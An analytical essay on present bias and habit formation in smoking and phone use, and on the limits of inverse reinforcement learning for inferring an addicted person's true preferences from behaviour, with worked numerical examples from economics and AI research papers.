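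A naive smoker would say $16, so her valuation does not reveal her present bias, but researchers can detect it when she abstains less often than she predicted. A smoker can also misjudge her cravings, and so be wrong about how a period of abstinence will change her chances of abstaining later. Researchers can detect this error by paying randomly chosen smokers to abstain for a while, measuring how much it helps them abstain afterwards, and comparing the result with what they expected. A smoker can make this mistake even with β = 1, and one with a low β can still judge her cravings perfectly.

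The smokers in Chaloupka, Levy and White's experiment failed to foresee that abstaining would help them later, whereas the phone users forecast their habit accurately but hardly acted on the forecast. Both mistakes would weaken people's response to an announced price before it takes effect. A warning about habit formation might help the smokers, but the phone users would already know what it said.

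The smokers' mistake also makes the tax evidence more puzzling. A woman who thinks smoking less in September won't make October any easier has no reason to prepare for an October tax. Yet new mothers did smoke less after states passed tax increases. They may have understood their habit better than the smokers in the experiment, since pregnancy gives women a lot of practice at trying to quit. Or they may have cut down for a reason unrelated to the habit. The mothers' own forecasts would have helped to settle this, but birth records don't contain any.

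### How far the results carry over

The phone experiment began in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and in its first survey, 88 percent of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. Comparisons between groups are still valid, because participants were assigned at random and every group lived through the same months. But people stuck at home with more free time may respond differently to a bonus than they would in an ordinary year. Participants' answers about whether they used their phones too much were similar to their answers about 2019, which suggests that the pandemic did not greatly change their self-control problems but is weaker evidence about their response to prices.

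A β estimated at one time scale may not apply at others. In the model, a person's "present" lasts one three-week period. But people set limits that took effect the next morning, so the temptation they were guarding against must be less than a day away. The problem is worse for cigarettes, because a craving lasts minutes, taxes change over months and the worst harm arrives decades later.

All the calculations also assume that a habit is a single stock that fades steadily. The handwashing experiment gives some reason to doubt this. According to the American Economic Association, households that received tickets washed 62 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those with only a dispenser, and the difference gradually disappeared after the tickets stopped. It came back the following winter, when the households that had once received tickets washed nearly twice as much as the others.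 A stock that only fades can't produce this return. The families seem to have learned a habit tied to winter. Former smokers who crave a cigarette in a particular bar may be similar, and a formula that tracks only how much they have smoked recently will miss the bar's effect.

Nicotine is also more addictive than phones. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut people's time on the six apps by 39 percent, which means much of that time can't have been worth a lot to them. Giving it up also doesn't cause physical withdrawal. A smoker has more to gain by preparing for a price rise, which could make her look further ahead than a phone user does, but she also has more to lose by giving up this month's cigarettes. The 12 percent from the phone experiment is therefore a poor guess for smokers, and could be too high or too low. To get a figure for them, researchers would have to announce a price rise to randomly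 chosen smokers, measure their smoking directly and ask for their forecasts, then offer a limit that they couldn't get around by buying more cigarettes at a shop.

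## Learning a person's values from addictive behaviour

An assistant on a smoker's phone could record what she buys and where she goes, then try to infer what she wants so that it can help her get it. Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with a record of someone's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them.

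To do this, the program needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how a person's values lead to actions. The usual rule is that people discount exponentially and mostly choose the best option, but sometimes make mistakes, with serious mistakes less common than minor ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices use nearly the same equations. The method worked well in a Google Maps project described in the paper, which estimated drivers' tastes from 110 million trips and improved route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent. Few drivers wish in advance that something would stop them from taking the quicker road, so it does little harm to assume that they choose roughly what they want, but this assumption is much riskier for smokers.

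### Equal odds on A and B

Suppose the program starts with even odds that its user is smoker A, who is present-biased, or smoker B, the rational addict. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if she is A divided by its probability if she is B. The program records how much she smokes each month, in a place where smokers never hear of a price rise more than a month ahead. With a tiny adjustment to B's tastes, A and B respond to such price rises in exactly the same way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds are still even after thirty years of data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about any two reward functions that produce the same behaviour.

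Price rises announced two months ahead would help, but very slowly, because A responds only slightly more to them than B does. An estimate as precise as Gruber and Köszegi's, which used eight years of American births, would typically move the odds from 50–50 to about 51–49.

The program would have to help her without knowing whether she is A or B. A would like the self-locking cigarette case, while B might prefer help finding cheaper cigarettes.

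A program that assumes exponential discounting rules out A's true preferences. It would fit B's δ of 0.797 to A's behaviour and wrongly infer that she hardly cares about next year. Its forecasts of her smoking would still be right every month, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

If the program doesn't keep track of her habit either, it will count her craving as a taste for cigarettes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can absorb the effects of whatever the model omits, including people's beliefs and constraints. For example, a smoker who buys from an expensive corner shop because she doesn't know about a cheaper one will appear to prefer the corner shop.

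### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

Rawat and Rust give a simple method for fitting anyone's behaviour perfectly, which sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If a woman smokes on 90 percent of occasions, smoking gets a reward of −0.11 and abstaining gets −2.30. Under the usual behavioural model, someone with these rewards smokes exactly 90 percent of the time, whatever her discount factor. But the rewards don't account for the later harm of smoking, so if cigarettes became twice as harmful, the model would still predict that she smokes 90 percent of the time.

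In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap in simulations. They gave artificial agents various biases and had them move around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Programs then inferred the rewards from the agents' movements. The researchers tested how well each program predicted an agent's moves after the grid's walls had changed, and calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

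The table gives the results for a naive agent with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away typically gets a weight of 1/(1 + kd). Like β-δ discounting, hyperbolic discounting makes the agent change its mind as a temptation gets close.

| How the program models the agent's planning | Moves predicted correctly | Share of reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learns it freely, together with the rewards | 71% | 3% |
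| Learns it, starting from an optimal planner | 62% | 88% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 59% | 91% |
| Assumes it is near-optimal and calculates exactly | 25% | 96% |

The programs that predicted the agent better were worse at inferring its goals. The most accurate program could adjust the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the agent's behaviour, even if the rewards were wrong. Choosing a program by its predictions would therefore mean choosing the one that had learned almost nothing about the agent's goals. The low accuracy in the last row isn't as bad as it looks, since several moves are often equally good.

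Online platforms face this problem when they judge what people want by how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make its users happy but sees only their behaviour. After each video, the user on reflection still wants more with probability q. With probability p, impulse carries her on to the next video whether or not she wants it. On average, she wants to watch 1/(1 − q) videos, and impulse adds another p/(1 − p).

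Suppose a video is worth 4 to her while she still wants to watch and 0 afterwards, and she values the time she loses to each video at 1. The table compares two feeds with invented values of p and q.

| | Feed 1 | Feed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she still wants more, q | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that impulse carries her on, p | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Videos she wants to watch | 5 | 2 |
| Extra videos she watches on impulse | 1 | 4 |
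| Average session | 6 | 6 |
| Net value to her | 14 | 2 |

In this model, swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, not just the average, so however many sessions the platform records, it can't learn from their lengths which feed it was showing her.

Trying to improve the feed can make things worse. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a platform that can raise p alone and chooses content to make sessions as long as possible. They prove that this content has exactly zero value to the user, because the platform raises p until she is about to quit. If it raises p further, she quits "cold turkey" after a long period of rising engagement.

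They suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay, which would distinguish those who wanted five videos from those who wanted two. Satisfaction surveys could also work, because people are happier after longer sessions with Feed 1, while with Feed 2 their satisfaction falls once sessions pass a certain length. A platform could use a fairly small survey to decide how far to trust its much larger record of behaviour.

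The model has no habit stock, so watching videos today doesn't make anyone want more tomorrow. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from addiction in Becker and Murphy's model. Adding a habit would give the platform even more possible explanations for a long session.

### Inferring tastes and temptation together

A program can also infer a person's weaknesses. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that a model could predict a smoker's behaviour well without showing that she wishes she could quit. They built a program that compares many possible people, each with her own tastes, beliefs, discount rate and tendency to slip. Some don't discount, while others discount hyperbolically and are either naive or sophisticated about it. The program calculates how likely each possible person would be to take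 the observed actions, then applies Bayes' rule.

The test case is a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops. Alice heads for the café by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth goes to the café by a longer route that avoids that shop.

The same tastes can lead to both routes, as an example with invented numbers shows. A donut gives a pleasure of 10 on arrival and a harm of 6 one step later, a café meal gives 18 one step after arrival, and k is 1. Alice starts five steps from the café, three from the donut shop on her route and two from the other donut shop. At the start, she values the café at 18/7 = 2.6 and the nearer donut shop at 10/3 − 6/4 = 1.8, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the donut shop on her route, a donut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café, still two steps away, is worth only 18/4 = 4.5, so she buys the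 donut. Beth foresees this temptation and avoids it by taking a seven-step route to the café. The longer route lowers the café's value at the start to 18/9 = 2.0, which is still more than the 1.8 for the nearer donut shop.

If Alice had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had simply wanted the café, she would have kept walking. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

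Another test uses three trips by one person. She ends up at a donut shop twice and at the café once, by the long route. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought she preferred the café.

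This agreement is weak evidence for the program. With only 50 people, the margin of error on 54 percent is about 14 points, twice what Evans and colleagues report, so people in general could easily be evenly split. A probability of 0.59 isn't a confident conclusion either, although it rises if the program initially assigns a low probability to very noisy choices. Even perfect agreement would show only that the program's inferences match people's, which may be wrong. The test does show that allowing for temptation can reverse the conclusion a program would reach by counting visits.

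The program also needs information about the person's beliefs. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the town and showed them earlier trips to the café. These people rated temptation as the best explanation for both routes. Other people, given neither piece of information, more often suggested that Alice didn't know the nearer donut shop was open, or that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The program also ranked explanations of this kind above temptation.

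Alice changes course halfway, and Beth takes a longer walk to avoid temptation. These choices allow the program to distinguish what a person values from what tempts her. Monthly cigarette totals don't record such choices, so A's or B's totals alone would not change the program's initial odds of rational addiction versus present bias. It would need evidence such as a smoker walking an extra block to avoid the tobacconist or leaving her bank card at home.

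When a program has data on such behaviour, a biased person may even be easier to learn from than a rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver merging into traffic. A rational driver merges the same way whether or not she likes going fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes speed, so her driving reveals her taste. In the paper's simulations, most of the biases tested made people's rewards easier to infer when set to some strength, provided the program had the right model of the bias.

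When the program instead treated biased people as rational but noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A program that assumes every smoker is like B takes this risk. Chan and colleagues also found that a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging because a program might have a rough estimate of how present-biased smokers are without having any one smoker's β.

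### When the program knows how she discounts

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that a person's behaviour can leave her values badly ambiguous, even to a program that knows exactly how she discounts.

They model three types of people, all of whom occasionally slip. Two are the familiar naive and sophisticated types. The third is a resolute person, who makes the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it even if her preferences change. With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way.

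Their example is a gym membership, where a person gives rewards t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefit a period later is 30. Before she buys it, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. The resolute person buys a membership and exercises, the naive one buys it and goes home, and the sophisticated one never buys it.

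A second naive woman gets a pleasure of 1 from buying a membership, finds exercise mildly unpleasant at −1 and gets no benefit from it. Like the first woman, she values buying at 1 and exercising at −1, so the two behave identically, even in how often they slip. If every period counts equally, the first woman should buy the membership and exercise, for a total of 13, while the second should buy it and never go. A program given both women's naivety and exact discounting still can't identify which of them would benefit from encouragement to exercise.

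The ambiguity arises because we can learn from behaviour only how a person compares the options she has at one moment. Skalse and Abate prove that if we raise or lower the values of all her options in a given situation by the same amount, another reward function always produces the new values. They show that these shifts are the only source of ambiguity for naive and sophisticated people, but they do not work out exactly what remains ambiguous for resolute people.

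Exponential discounting leaves a similar but less serious ambiguity. Every reward function that fits an exponential discounter's behaviour implies the same best actions, at least while her environment stays the same. Rawat and Rust note that these reward functions can lead to different predictions once it changes.

With other kinds of discounting, the best actions can differ even in the original environment. Skalse and Abate prove this for almost any task in which a person's choices affect where she ends up. Their condition is that she weights the next period, relative to now, differently from the exponential standard used to judge what is best for her. Smoker A's weight is 0.7, and the standard's is 1. When the standard is a person's own long-run preferences, the condition holds for every β below 1.

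Skalse and Abate conclude in their introduction that inverse reinforcement learning can't identify the correct optimal policy for such people. This goes a little further than their theorems, which show that at least one wrong reward function always fits the behaviour as well as the right one, but not that a sensible program would choose it. The theorems also cover a single fixed environment in which the task always ends, and they allow the reward for each action in each situation to be any number. A program built on the assumption that buying a gym membership gives nobody any pleasure could rule out the second woman.

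It could also ask both women, before they buy, to make a binding choice between exercising and going home. The first would choose to exercise, which is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to her at that point. The second would choose to go home, because exercising is worth −0.5 to her.

### Letting the planner be anything

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They call the rule that turns a person's rewards into behaviour a planner, and they place no restrictions on it. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the person's behaviour regardless.

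A smoker's behaviour is consistent with some absurd explanations. She might want nothing and smoke mechanically. She might want exactly what she does at every moment. Or she might hate everything she does and always fail to get what she wants. Observing her for longer won't rule any of these out, because each fits whatever she does in any situation.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule these explanations out. Describing any of them takes barely longer than describing the behaviour itself, so Armstrong and Mindermann find them among the simplest available. They argue, but do not prove, that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include all the details of human bias. They do prove that reversing both the rewards and the planner in the correct explanation gives an opposite explanation that is about equally simple. All this assumes a programming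 language in which basic operations are short to write, which seems a mild requirement.

Smokers A and B present a much smaller problem. Both maximize a discounted sum of utility, and the program has to infer only their β, their δ and their exact tastes. They match on one kind of data, but a binding choice made a month in advance separates them. The program can use that choice as evidence only because it assumes that the smoker belongs to the family described by β and δ. Without that assumption, the choice would prove nothing, because a woman who locks away her cigarettes might simply like locking things away.

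Shah and colleagues tried to assume less by having a neural network learn from data how a person plans. They still had to assume that she plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to either assume that she is close to optimal or give the program her rewards in some tasks. When agents were naive and also chose noisily, the program given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples recovered 98.5 percent of the available reward. The same network recovered 77 percent when it had learned from agents that were noisy but otherwise rational.

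When agents made no random mistakes, though, learning the bias was no better than ignoring it. A naive agent usually ended up at the best square anyway, so a program that assumed optimal planning could still identify that square. The network also planned poorly. For agents that were optimal, it got about 87 percent of the reward, compared with 98 percent for exact calculation.

Neither of the alternative assumptions suits addiction. If the program assumes that a smoker's choices are close to optimal, it assumes away much of A's problem. If it relies on known rewards instead, they would have to come from tasks in which it's obvious what she wants, such as earning money for dull work. But Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, so her β for money may not be her β for cigarettes.

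### People who are still learning

Some smokers make mistakes because they are new to smoking. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a program can infer from someone who is still finding out what is good for her. In one of their two models, they assume only that her average regret per period, the reward she loses compared with the best possible behaviour, shrinks towards zero.

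The program can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her most recent choice in each situation. But it can't generally learn how much she likes the alternatives. Someone who has settled on thrillers behaves the same way whether she finds comedies almost as good or unbearable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other model assumes that she slips more often between options she values similarly, and that her estimates of their value gradually become correct. How often she slips then shows how strong her preferences are, and they prove that a simple method can recover this strength from how often she chooses each option. They conjecture that a program could also learn to match her behaviour closely.

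These guarantees might cover a teenager who doesn't yet know how addictive cigarettes are, but they don't cover a naive smoker who never learns. If the cigarette is worth 8 this month and −10 next month, a smoker with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 loses 2 by her long-run preferences every month she smokes, so her average loss never shrinks. A program that copied her latest choice would always recommend smoking.

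### What a program could do for a smoker

A program that can act as well as watch could learn more by paying its user small amounts not to smoke, announcing some payments for this week, some for next month and some for two months ahead. In theory this can separate β from δ, as tax announcements with different lead times could. Rawat and Rust describe related results for people who discount exponentially. Observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant, and observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

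An app could run such experiments on random dates, and far more often than states announce taxes. But it would have to pay people for months, and the payments would change the habits being measured. Pooling data across users would save time, but a mixture of patient and impatient people might then look like present bias.

Offering choices in advance is cheaper. Suppose the program offers a free lock for next month's cigarettes. Half of present-biased smokers accept, and the others refuse because they are naive or want to stay flexible. Another 10 percent of rational addicts accept by mistake. If a smoker is equally likely to be either type at first, the probability that she is present-biased rises to 83 percent if she accepts and falls only to 36 percent if she refuses. A refusal is therefore not strong evidence that she is content. The program should also be careful about what it offers,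 because most of the Filipino smokers who opened a commitment account lost their deposits.

Asking for forecasts is easy and could help identify a naive smoker, but it can't distinguish A from B, because both women predict their own smoking correctly. The program could also ask how much they would like to smoke next month. A should give a lower number than her forecast, but B might too, if she imagines there would be no withdrawal.

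If the program can't collect any of this evidence, it can stay uncertain and avoid help that would be harmful if its guess were wrong. In March, the earlier fine of 2 for smoking in April is worth 1.4 to a smoker with β = 0.7 and −0.7 to the exponential smoker with δ = 0.7. If the program assigns equal probability to the two types and treats their scales as comparable, imposing the fine has an expected value of 0.35. If the program only offers the fine, the exponential smoker turns it down and loses nothing, so the expected value rises to 0.7, provided that the present-biased smoker is sophisticated. If she is naive, she doesn't see that she needs help and turns the fine down too, so the offer is worth nothing.

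Even complete knowledge of A's β, δ and tastes would not settle which of her requests the program should follow. The program could predict that in March she will ask it to lock up April's cigarettes, and that in April she will ask for the key. Choosing between these requests requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which observations alone can't supply. Evans and colleagues count undiscounted utility as what a person really prefers, and Kleinberg and colleagues side with the user's reflective self. A programmer who believed that A should decide each month for herself would have the program give her the key.
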